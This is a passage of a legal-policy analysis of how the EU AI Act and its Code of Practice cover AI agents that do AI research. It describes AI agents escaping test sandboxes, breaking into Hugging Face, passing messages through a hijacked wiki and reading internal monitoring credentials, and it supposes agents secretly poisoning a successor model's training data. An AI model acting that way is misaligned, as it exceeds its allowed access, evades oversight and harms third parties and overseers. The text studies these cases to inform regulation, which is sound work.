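The Code treats AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes the abilities to "automate AI research and development", to self-improve and to evade human oversight. Every signatory must also assess four named risks, including loss of control, which the Code attributes partly to models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The Code is more detailed on this point than Recital 110, which briefly mentions models training other models.

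A signatory therefore has to evaluate Model A's ability to do research even if it advertises the model only as a chatbot. Pistillo points out that several leading companies already ran such evaluations under their own safety policies. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the results.

The company has to keep assessing the model throughout its lifecycle. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses, which might depend on the amount of training, the number of users or the tools available to the model. Giving Model A permission to edit Model C's training code on 1 October would be an obvious trigger point, because tools change what a model can do. The company has to carry out a full assessment before release, and again whenever it has reason to believe its earlier justification no longer holds.

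Two of the Code's less prominent provisions apply quite directly to research agents:

- If a signatory deploys systems that contain its own released model, its monitoring after release must cover the model inside those systems. The agents running on Model A are such systems, so watching only what customers do with the chat product would not be enough.
- Signatories must protect against "insider threats", which the Code defines to include AI models as well as people. They have to reduce the risk of sabotage to model training, for example by checking the training data for signs of tampering. They must also isolate models to reduce the risk that one copies its own weights elsewhere.

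Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Suppose the company finds on 10 October that Model A sometimes conceals errors in the code it writes for Model C, and decides that the risk is unacceptable. It would have to reduce the risk before letting the agents continue, perhaps by having engineers review their changes.

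This is the closest the Code comes to limiting automated research, but the company itself defines the levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and judges whether a model has reached them. Anthropic's threshold illustrates the difficulty, although it comes from Anthropic's own policy. A calculated factor of 1.97 was reported publicly as less than two, and three months later Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company in the running example could also easily avoid the rule by moving the work from Model A to Model B, unless the Act covers Model B.

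### Duties during development and the pre-market exclusion

The Code's duties before release seem to contradict the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8). Signatories to the Code recognise that they should reduce systemic risks during development "before and after" a model goes on the market. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the obligations apply from the start of pre-training. If Model C is a new model, the Act can't both exclude its training and regulate that training from the first day.

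There is no such conflict for Model A, because it was released in March. Pistillo also warns against confusing whether the Act covers internal use with what the provider of a covered model must do before releasing it. The lifecycle duties concern only the latter, so they do not show that the Act covers a model its developer never intends to release.

The two rules are compatible if the duties that apply on release also cover what the company did before it. Suppose the company releases Model C on 1 April 2027. It must have completed a full risk assessment by then, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so testing would have to begin by early March. The company would also have to show that it had assessed the model's risks during training. If it had not, it would be in breach from 1 April, even though the Act did not apply to the training at the time. The company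 would not be in breach if it kept Model C for internal use and that use did not count as placing the model on the market.

On this reading, the lifecycle duties are effectively conditions for a lawful release. A company that plans to sell its model must meet them during training, because it can't run the missing tests later. They do not bind a company that has decided not to sell its model, even if the model is just as capable.

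Article 52 is harder to explain this way, because a duty to notify the Commission during training makes little sense if it begins only with release. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the recital, says the deadline is early because developers plan training and allocate computing power in advance. The deadline could still be read as covering only released models that pass the threshold through further training, but the recital's reason fits new models better. Notification is therefore the duty most likely to apply before release despite Article 2(8).

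Measure 4.2 covers "development", but it can't fill the gap for Model C. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to something Article 2(8) excludes. A signatory that trained Model C despite an unacceptable risk would break its commitment and might lose the benefit of the Code, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act.

### No general duty of human oversight

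Article 14 requires human oversight of agents that are building a more powerful model only if the agents are high-risk systems. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.

The list of high-risk uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI research is not among them. An agent could still fall within the list if it did other work, such as assigning tasks to engineers based on their behaviour, which comes under employment. The list also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and the Act's recitals give fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that restarts a failed training run in such a centre does not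 have that kind of safety function.

Article 14 therefore does not require a human overseer for agents that design a company's next general-purpose model. The Code lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider it, but they may still conclude that automated monitoring is enough.

According to Google DeepMind's figures, 88 per cent of code changes needed a person's help, so about 12 per cent did not. The Act would not forbid the company from raising that 12 per cent to 90 per cent. This might require a new risk assessment, and the Code provides for a review of the Framework when a material change in how a company develops its models can be expected to make a risk unacceptable. But the company would not need anyone's permission. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is about right, a research staff that has not grown already has only a tenth as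 much time to check each piece of work.

### What a report on Model A would reveal about Model C

The Model Report is the AI Office's best regular source of information about research automation. In it, the company has to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (Measure 7.1). The company also has to describe, at a high level, how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how "more advanced models" may differ from its current ones (Measure 7.3).

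The table assumes that the company has signed the Code, that Model A remains among its most capable released models, and that Model C is a new model.

| Date | Document | What the AI Office would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | First Model Report on Model A | Plans up to early September, including how more advanced models may differ. This should give some idea of Model B but perhaps nothing of Model C. |
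| 2 September 2026 | Six-monthly update | That the company expects to use Model A to build another model, and how that model may differ from Model A |
| After 1 October 2026 | Earlier update, if the agents' new work materially undermines the previous risk assessment | What Model A now does in research, and why the company still considers the risk acceptable |
| By 30 November 2026 | Notification of Model C, if Article 52 applies before release | That Model C will pass the computing threshold |
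| 2 March 2027 | Next six-monthly update | How the company has used Model A in building Model C since the autumn |
| 1 April 2027 | Model Report on Model C, if the company releases it | How the company developed Model C, with its evaluations and remaining risks |

The company can skip a six-monthly update if Model A's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. On 2 March 2027 the planned decision on Model C is 30 days away, so the company could honestly use the second exception, and go straight to the report on Model C, only if it had already settled on a release.

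The reports would probably contain fewer redactions than METR's published assessment. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted reports unless national security law requires redactions, so Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence from the public would not apply. A separate provision requires information about developments that materially change the systemic risks. Its examples are technical, such as new architectures, but a company that found AI had doubled its rate of progress would struggle to explain why this was irrelevant. In its Framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and an honest estimate would have to account for the faster pace.

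Even so, a report could comply with a fairly vague description. "Model A proposes experiments and writes training code for our next model" would be enough to answer the question about its use. The Code does not expressly require the company to report how many agents are working, what share of their changes nobody reviews, or how much faster the research has become. METR needed eleven weeks, interviews and internal data to estimate the speedup at Anthropic, and the result was still very uncertain. The AI Office can ask for more, though it would first need some reason to do so. Signatories have to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, which should include the design of the research agents, and provide it on request.

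The reports also cover Model A, not the company's research as a whole. If the company gradually moves the work on Model C to agents running on Model B, its updates on Model A will cover less and less of that work. Measure 7.3 covers the use of other models to improve Model A, so the company would have to mention Model B if it used Model B for that purpose. It would not have to prepare a report on Model B's own capabilities and risks unless the Act treats internal use as placing the model on the market.

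## OpenAI's internal research model and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage. A Commission official has since argued that the AI Act can apply to a model under test if it escapes and affects the Union market. If that is right, the Act could apply to a model like Model B after an accident, even if its internal use did not count as placing it on the market.

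### How agents under test reached Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. On 8 July agents began to get around the controls and reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

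The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were stuck on their test and were looking for something useful there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and some joined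 even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The figures are approximate, and the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Two OpenAI models took part in the break-in. The internal-only research model "had the broadest confirmed role", according to OpenAI, and its agents carried out the main chain of the attack. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups of agents. Only a small number of employees used it, for internal research. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did less, but one repeated part of the attack on another server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

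OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model" in its first statement, on 21 July, but added a week later that the model "was never intended for public release". The change makes little difference to the pre-market exclusion, which probably covers a model whether or not its developer plans to release it. But it could matter for the duty to notify the Commission during training, if that duty depends on plans for a release.

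OpenAI had several early warnings. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

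### The Union's response up to December 2026

The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Union did little in public at first. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

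On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. It asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers in the Union, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and does not present them as a response to the break-in.

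Two older incidents came to light in September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and filled it with about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. On 11 September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report.

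Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Both outlets relied on the Commission, which did not publish any filing, so it remains uncertain whether OpenAI submitted one.

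On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it on the Act. The agenda covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the other topics were external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, but she did not name the companies.

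That day Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case also dated from the summer, when one of its recent models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. It is not clear whether the reported requests were the August ones or later ones about the two break-ins.

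A request for information is an early step in enforcement and does not mean that the company has broken the law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the first of three powers the AI Office can use in sequence. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets separate rules for opening proceedings and for letting a company comment on preliminary findings before any fine. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had reached neither stage with OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026.

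The requests also do not show that the Commission has authority over unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the Union, so the AI Office can ask how they secure and monitor those models whether or not the Act covers a research prototype. If a company refused to answer questions about an unreleased model, the Commission would have to defend its interpretation of the Act.

### What counts as a serious incident

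Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a systemic-risk model must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The Act defines a serious incident by its results. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

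- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under Union law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face break-in could meet this definition in two ways. Taking private code and data could be serious harm to property if "property" includes data, which the Act does not specify. If the agents obtained personal data, the break-in could also have led to a breach of privacy duties. Nobody died, and a website for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure.

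The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines. According to The Next Web, reports are due within five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, the five-day deadline was 25 July and the fifteen-day deadline was 4 August. The Act's definition does not include cybersecurity breaches, so only the voluntary Code would cover a breach that caused none of the listed harms.

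The wiki and RubyGems incidents are much harder to fit into the definition, because nobody has shown that either caused serious harm. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's filings that the company may read the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That reading is defensible on the evidence so far. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) accepts the report OpenAI filed on the wiki incident and suggests that the company had little reason not to file it, because the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

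Hennis also points out that the Code covers "near misses", which the Act does not mention. A signatory must consider them when it identifies risks, and must reassess its safety Framework if they suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But it does not have to report each one to the AI Office.

This leaves out the events that would have been most useful for a regulator to know about. The agents that reached the internet in late May had caused no known serious harm, so the Act probably did not require a report. But the research model was in training while agents had this access and an improvised message board. When OpenAI removed the board, agents running on the trained model built another and used it to organise the attack on Hugging Face. The behaviour had begun about two months before there was harm to report.

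### Whether an escape brings a model under the Act

The official who explained the Commission's position to Euronews spoke on condition of anonymity. Bot Mutiny quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

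Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought that the legislature had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

Küsters had reached a similar conclusion in August in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. He reasoned that the pre-market exclusion covers an internal test of an unreleased model, and that only providers of models on the market must report incidents. The incident therefore probably fell outside the reporting rules. He wants this gap closed because developers run the most demanding tests before release, and he asks the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during such tests.

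Part of the Commission's argument is persuasive. The pre-market exclusion covers "research, testing or development activity", and breaking into another company's servers is hardly a normal part of testing a model. A court could hold that the exclusion covers the test but not the resulting attack. This would fit the reasons for the exclusion, since protecting freedom of research does not require allowing damage to other people's systems.

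But even after a model loses the exclusion, another provision must make the Act apply and give the company a duty. The table compares the candidate provisions with what happened at Hugging Face.

| Provision | What it requires | Does the escape qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | As part of a commercial activity, the company supplies a model or system to the Union market for use or distribution | No. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. |
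| Putting into service | The company supplies a system for first use, by a deployer or by itself, for its intended purpose | No. OpenAI intended the agents to attack their assigned targets, not Hugging Face. |
| Output used in the Union, Article 2(1)(c) | A provider or deployer outside the Union has a system whose output is used inside it | Doubtful. Commands that run on a server in the Union might be output, but Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". |
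| Testing in real-world conditions | The company temporarily tests a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act | No. OpenAI did not plan a test outside its sandboxes. |
| Systemic risk | A risk from the most capable models has a significant impact on the Union market | Perhaps, but this definition does not determine whom the Act binds. |

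The official's phrase probably came from the definition of systemic risk, which is where the Act treats an impact on the Union market as important. But the definition does not make the developer of an unreleased model a provider, so a model can pose a systemic risk without anyone having a duty under the Act to reduce it.

Article 2(1)(c) is closer to what the Commission needs, because it can apply to a company that has not placed its system on the Union market. But it covers only AI systems, whereas the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models. Even if the agents' commands counted as output used in the Union, the Act would cover the agents as systems, and it imposes few duties for systems that are not high-risk.

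The exception for real-world testing has a similar weakness, since the detailed rules on such tests apply to high-risk systems. It would also be odd to conclude from a break-in that OpenAI should have obtained the consent of Hugging Face's users.

The Commission could still argue from the Act's purpose, but a court can use purpose only to choose between plausible readings of a provision, and no provision makes the Act apply because of an effect on the market. The Court of Justice has also long held that a penalty must have a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Scannell's view is therefore more convincing for a model that the Act does not already cover, at least if the Commission wants to impose a fine.

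The comparison with a virus also gives the Commission little support, because the Union regulates laboratories before anything leaks. Under a 2009 directive, anyone who works with genetically modified micro-organisms in containment must first assess the risks, choose suitable containment measures and, in general, notify the authorities. The AI Act has no equivalent rules for testing unreleased models. If it applied only after an escape, it would be too late for OpenAI to carry out the risk assessment that might have prevented the escape. And if the Commission fined OpenAI for not having assessed the risk beforehand, it would be enforcing the Act in the testing phase after all.

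### The released model in the attack

The Commission has a simpler argument that does not depend on the escape. GPT-5.6 Sol has been released and is available in Europe, and its provider must report serious incidents, as the Digital SME Alliance pointed out before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Küsters discusses only the unreleased model, although OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol in its first statement.

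OpenAI's duties under the Act should be the same even if the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol in a special configuration, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model when its provider develops it further, and here OpenAI had apparently not even changed the weights. Once a model is on the market, the pre-market exclusion no longer covers tests on it. The Commission also generally treats AI agents as AI systems, so an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol can cause a "serious incident" as the Act defines it. Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty to incidents that occur while customers are using the model.

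OpenAI could also argue that GPT-5.6 Sol did too little to be responsible for the harm. Its agents took part in the communication and entered a production server, but agents running on the research model found the main way in. The Act's definition covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which weakens this argument. The agents also pooled their work, and one GPT-5.6 agent read protected data with a credential it had taken from the shared message board. Deciding which model was responsible for each part of such an attack would be difficult, and a provider could easily avoid reporting if it were allowed to attribute the harm to another of its own models.

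This distinction between the two models may explain why legal writers disagree about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was in the same test partly by luck, and its role is enough to support both conclusions. Without its agents, the break-in would have been much the same, because the research model drove the main attack. But OpenAI could then have argued that no model on the market was involved, which would have put the duty to report in serious doubt.

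The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies the same gap, since the model mainly responsible for the breach was never placed on the market. A company could deliberately widen this gap by running its most dangerous tests only on unreleased models. It might also have good reasons to do so, because it usually most needs to measure the abilities of its newest model.

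The internal-use argument could also be made for OpenAI's research model, but it is weaker than for Model B, which employees also use for everyday coding. OpenAI says a few people used its model for internal research, which is close to the exception in Article 3(63) for research before release. If employees had also used it for ordinary programming, Recital 97 might have brought it under the Act before the break-in. The Commission could then have treated the attack as a possible serious incident involving a model already covered, without needing to rely on the escape.

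Less is publicly known about the Anthropic incident. According to Euronews, it happened during testing, before the model was on the EU market. If that is correct and no released model took part, the Commission could not use the argument available for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's case would be a better test than OpenAI's of whether an escape alone can make the Act apply.

### Agents that never leave the company

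The Commission's reading would extend the Act to some accidents it otherwise doesn't cover. Suppose agents running only on Model B break out of the company's network on 20 November while working on Model C, and damage the servers of a parts supplier in Germany. The company maintains that internal use is not supply. The Commission could still intervene under the official's reading, because the agents had affected the Union market. The ordinary reading would allow this only if the company's internal use had already brought Model B under the Act.

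But the Commission's reading does not cover agents that stay inside the company, even if they do something just as serious there. For example, on 19 July, in a test separate from the attack on Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to a cluster of computers in the company's research environment and reached credentials for other internal services. The Next Web reports that agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI says the agents' actions against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

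If the test is an effect on the EU market, the attack on Hugging Face may meet it, but the attack on OpenAI's research computers probably does not. Yet the internal attack is more relevant to the development of successor models. Companies train and test their next models on research clusters, and agents with administrator access to certain parts of one could change training data, raise a model's test scores or switch off monitoring without affecting anyone outside the company. There is no public evidence that the agents did any of this to a successor model in July, but the Commission's reading would not require a company to tell the AI Office if they had.

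The harm could also appear much later. In the running example, agents running on Model B might secretly alter Model C's training data on 3 December so that Model C ignores certain faults in code. If the company releases Model C in April 2027, it will at least have to account for the model's risks then. If it instead keeps Model C in-house to build Model D, Model C can pass the flaw on to Model D. The Commission's reading would not apply at any stage of this second case, because no agent has escaped and no customer has received anything.

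Using Model A for some of the work would give the AI Office more grounds to act, because the company already has duties for that model. A serious incident could occur entirely within the company, because the Act's definition does not require the damaged property to belong to someone else. If agents running on Model A destroyed an expensive training run, the company might have to report it, though it could object that lost computing time is not serious harm to property. If engineers stopped the agents in time, the attempt would be a near miss, not a serious incident.

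The escape-based reading gives developers a good reason to contain their agents, but not to check what contained agents are doing to the next model. Better containment would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. On this reading, though, a company with excellent security could automate all its research and remain outside the Act, while a less careful competitor doing the same work would come under it after its first escape. One can defend that result by arguing that product-safety law is meant to protect people outside the company. The defence is weaker if the agents are building a model that the company will later release, or that will be harder to contain than they are.

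It also assumes that the company will notice when containment starts to fail. OpenAI did not monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The AI Office has no such role for unreleased models, and it would probably hear of a contained incident only from the company or an employee.

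The Office has opened a whistleblower channel, as Mätzler notes, but the Act's whistleblower protection covers people who report infringements of the Act. An engineer who reported that agents had tampered with Model C would need reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied to the tampering, and lawyers and the Commission are disputing whether it does.

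## A laboratory outside the European Union

The company in the running example has its staff and computers in the Union, but most leading AI companies do most of their research in the United States. Suppose the company is in California and everything else stays the same, including the release of Model A in the Union.

The laboratory's location does not affect the company's duties for Model A. Article 2(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established. Article 55 requires the provider to assess systemic risks "at Union level" but does not limit where the harm starts. The provider must therefore assess the risk that Model A sabotages Model C's code in California if the resulting harm could reach the Union on a systemic scale.

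Whether the Act also covers the agents and Model B depends on what crosses the border.

| What reaches the Union | Provision most likely to apply | Are the agents covered as AI systems? | Is Model B covered as a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: agents, staff and results stay in California | None | No | Probably not |
| Access: staff in a Dublin office use the agents | Article 2(1)(a), putting into service; Article 2(1)(b) | Yes | Probably, if Recital 97 is a valid guide |
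| Results: Dublin staff use the agents' code and findings | Article 2(1)(c) | Probably | Probably not |
| Model C, when it goes on sale | Article 2(1)(a), for Model C | Probably not | Probably not |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which has been outside the Union since Brexit. Zurich is also outside the Union, and for the Act's purposes, research in either city is like research in California. Mistral AI, which has its headquarters in Paris, is in the same position as the original running example. The Dublin cases apply to an American company only if it has staff in a member state who share its internal tools or results.

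### Research that stays in California

If everything stays in California, the company has a good defence under the Act's definitions. Putting a system into service for the provider's own use means use "in the Union", and placing a model on the market means the Union market. Under Recital 97, Model B counts as placed on the market when the company puts a system containing it into service, but the company has put nothing into service in the Union. Under the same recital, systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital cannot extend the territory that an article sets.

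The Commission's best counterargument comes from its guidelines on general-purpose models. Their ninth example of market placement, which the law firm Freshfields reproduces, covers internal processes that are essential or "that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". The words "in the Union" describe the people whose rights are affected, and the example does not specify where the process has to take place.

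Suppose engineers in California use Model B to repair the company's chat product, which has customers in France. The Commission could argue that this process is essential to a service in the Union, and that the company has therefore placed Model B on the Union market. This would stretch the definition considerably. The Commission would have to explain why internal use counts as supply, as it would if the use took place in the Union, and also why work done in California counts as supply on the Union market.

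Article 2(1)(g) applies the Act to affected persons located in the Union, but Bartylla argues in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that this does not extend the Act's territorial scope. The European Parliament, which introduced the provision, expressly limited it to cases where someone had placed the system on the market or put it into service in the Union. The final wording is different, but Bartylla finds no evidence that the policy changed. On this view, harm to people in the Union does not by itself bring a foreign laboratory under the Act. The same reading counts against the claim that an escaped model comes under the Act by affecting the Union market.

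### A Dublin office that uses the agents

Suppose that on 15 September the company also gives 40 engineers in Dublin access to the agents running on Model B. It has then supplied the system for its own use in the Union, so it has put the system into service there. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a foreign developer makes an internal coding agent available to staff around the world, including some in the Union.

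The user's location is the most natural test of what counts as "in the Union", although Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how the phrase will be interpreted. The company might object that the agents run on servers in California, but the definition does not mention servers, and people would ordinarily say that someone in Dublin who uses an American chatbot is using it in Ireland. The Commission also treats access through an API as a way of placing a model on the Union market, even if the model runs elsewhere.

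Article 2(1)(b) also applies to deployers that are established or located in the Union. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat the organisation as the deployer when its employees follow its instructions, so the 40 engineers are not deployers themselves. The guidelines define authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how people use it, even without technical control. So if the Dublin office is an Irish subsidiary that decides what its engineers use the agents for, the subsidiary is a deployer in the Union. If head office makes those decisions, the Californian company is the deployer, and it is arguably "located" in the Union through its office.

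Being a deployer adds few obligations, because the Act's duties for deployers concern AI systems and few of those duties apply to a coding agent. Even the provider's duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine would probably not apply. The European Commission lists coding agents among the systems this duty covers, but it exempts coding assistants available only to professional developers, who know what they are using.

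The argument that model duties apply has to rely on Recital 97, which treats Model B as placed on the market once the company puts the agents into service in Dublin. The same argument applies to a company based in the Union, and its weakness in both cases is that no article states the rule.

The argument may be stronger if the Dublin office is a subsidiary. The company's best defence is that nobody outside it has received Model B, but an Irish subsidiary is a separate legal person. According to the Blue Guide, making a product available involves an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons, which can include a parent and its subsidiary. The company could still object that sharing tools within a corporate group is not a "commercial activity", and the Act does not settle the point.

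If the argument succeeds, the company has to evaluate Model B and assess its systemic risks, including those from the model's work in California, because of 40 users in the Dublin office. The Act has no separate category for a model that is on the market only in Dublin.

### A Dublin office that receives only the results

The company could instead keep the agents in California and send their results to Dublin. On 20 October, for example, agents running on Model B find a better way to schedule Model C's training. The company sends the agents' report and code to Dublin, where engineers use both in their own experiments.

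Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to companies outside the Union when their AI system's output "is used in the Union". Pistillo applies it to a nearly identical case, in which a foreign company uses an internal agent abroad to speed up AI research and shares the results with its staff in the Union, who use them there. The report is clearly output, and the code probably is too.

The main dispute about this provision is whether it requires intention. Under the European Commission's *Recital 22*, the Act should apply to the extent that the output is "intended to be used in the Union", but the article does not mention intention. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (Hickman and Harper, 2024) gives an example of what a literal reading could cover. A British design company uses an image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there.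 The design company would come under the Act even if its contract had prohibited use in the Union.

The European Commission has since rejected that result, at least for transparency duties. Its guidelines state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger the duties of a provider outside the Union. This does not help a company that itself sends the report to Dublin, because it intends the report to be used there. It might help if the company published a paper based on the agents' findings and a stranger in Milan applied them.

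The meaning of "used" is less clear. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) says the Act has no detailed test for it and that there is little guidance on results shared across a corporate group or passed through human reviewers. Suppose a Californian engineer reads the agents' report, checks it and sends Dublin a two-page memo. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that having a human make decisions between the AI and the final use could weaken the claim that the output came from an AI system. But *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* argues that people may still use an output if it informs or supports their decision. On that view, a memo that repeats the agents' training schedule should count as using their output, while one that takes only a general idea from the report might not.

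Bartylla proposes a test for where a system's output is used:

1. If the system regulates a physical environment, the output is used where that environment is.
2. If another Union law covers the activity and addresses similar risks, the output is used in the Union only when that law applies.
3. In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

This test suits Bartylla's examples, such as a foreign company that screens applicants for a job in the Union, but it works badly for AI research. A training schedule does not regulate a physical environment, no other Union law governs the design of training runs, and the people whom Model C may eventually affect are unknown. For outsourcing, where someone in the Union receives the output but not the system, Bartylla separately asks whether supplying the system to that recipient would have placed it on the Union market. This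 second test fits the Dublin office better, although the answer again depends on whether sharing within a corporate group counts as supply.

Even if Article 2(1)(c), the output rule, applies, it probably does not impose the duties for general-purpose models. As Bartylla notes, it covers AI systems but not those models. Recital 97 cannot bring in the model duties here, because it applies only if the company makes a system available or puts it into service. Under Recital 22, the output rule exists for systems that are "not placed on the market, put into service, or used in the Union". If Dublin receives only results, the company has not made the agents available or put them into service in the Union, which is the event that would connect them to Model B.

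Hardly any duties remain for the agents as systems. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's guidelines exclude source code and output that stays within an organisation behind safeguards such as access controls.

### Model C as the output of its builders

In the last case, the Union receives nothing until the company starts selling Model C there on 1 April 2027. The Act then applies to Model C as a model on the Union market. The Commission might also argue that Model C is the "output" of the agents that built it, and that the Act therefore covers the agents too.

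The Act's wording leaves some room to treat a successor model as an output of the agents that built it. The Act's list of outputs is not exhaustive, and a trained model is a file of numbers that could loosely count as "content". The agents chose the experiments, wrote the code and perhaps generated some of the data. According to Recital 22, the output rule is meant to prevent circumvention of the Act and to protect people in the Union. A company that moves its research abroad and then sells the resulting model in the Union may seem to be circumventing the Act.

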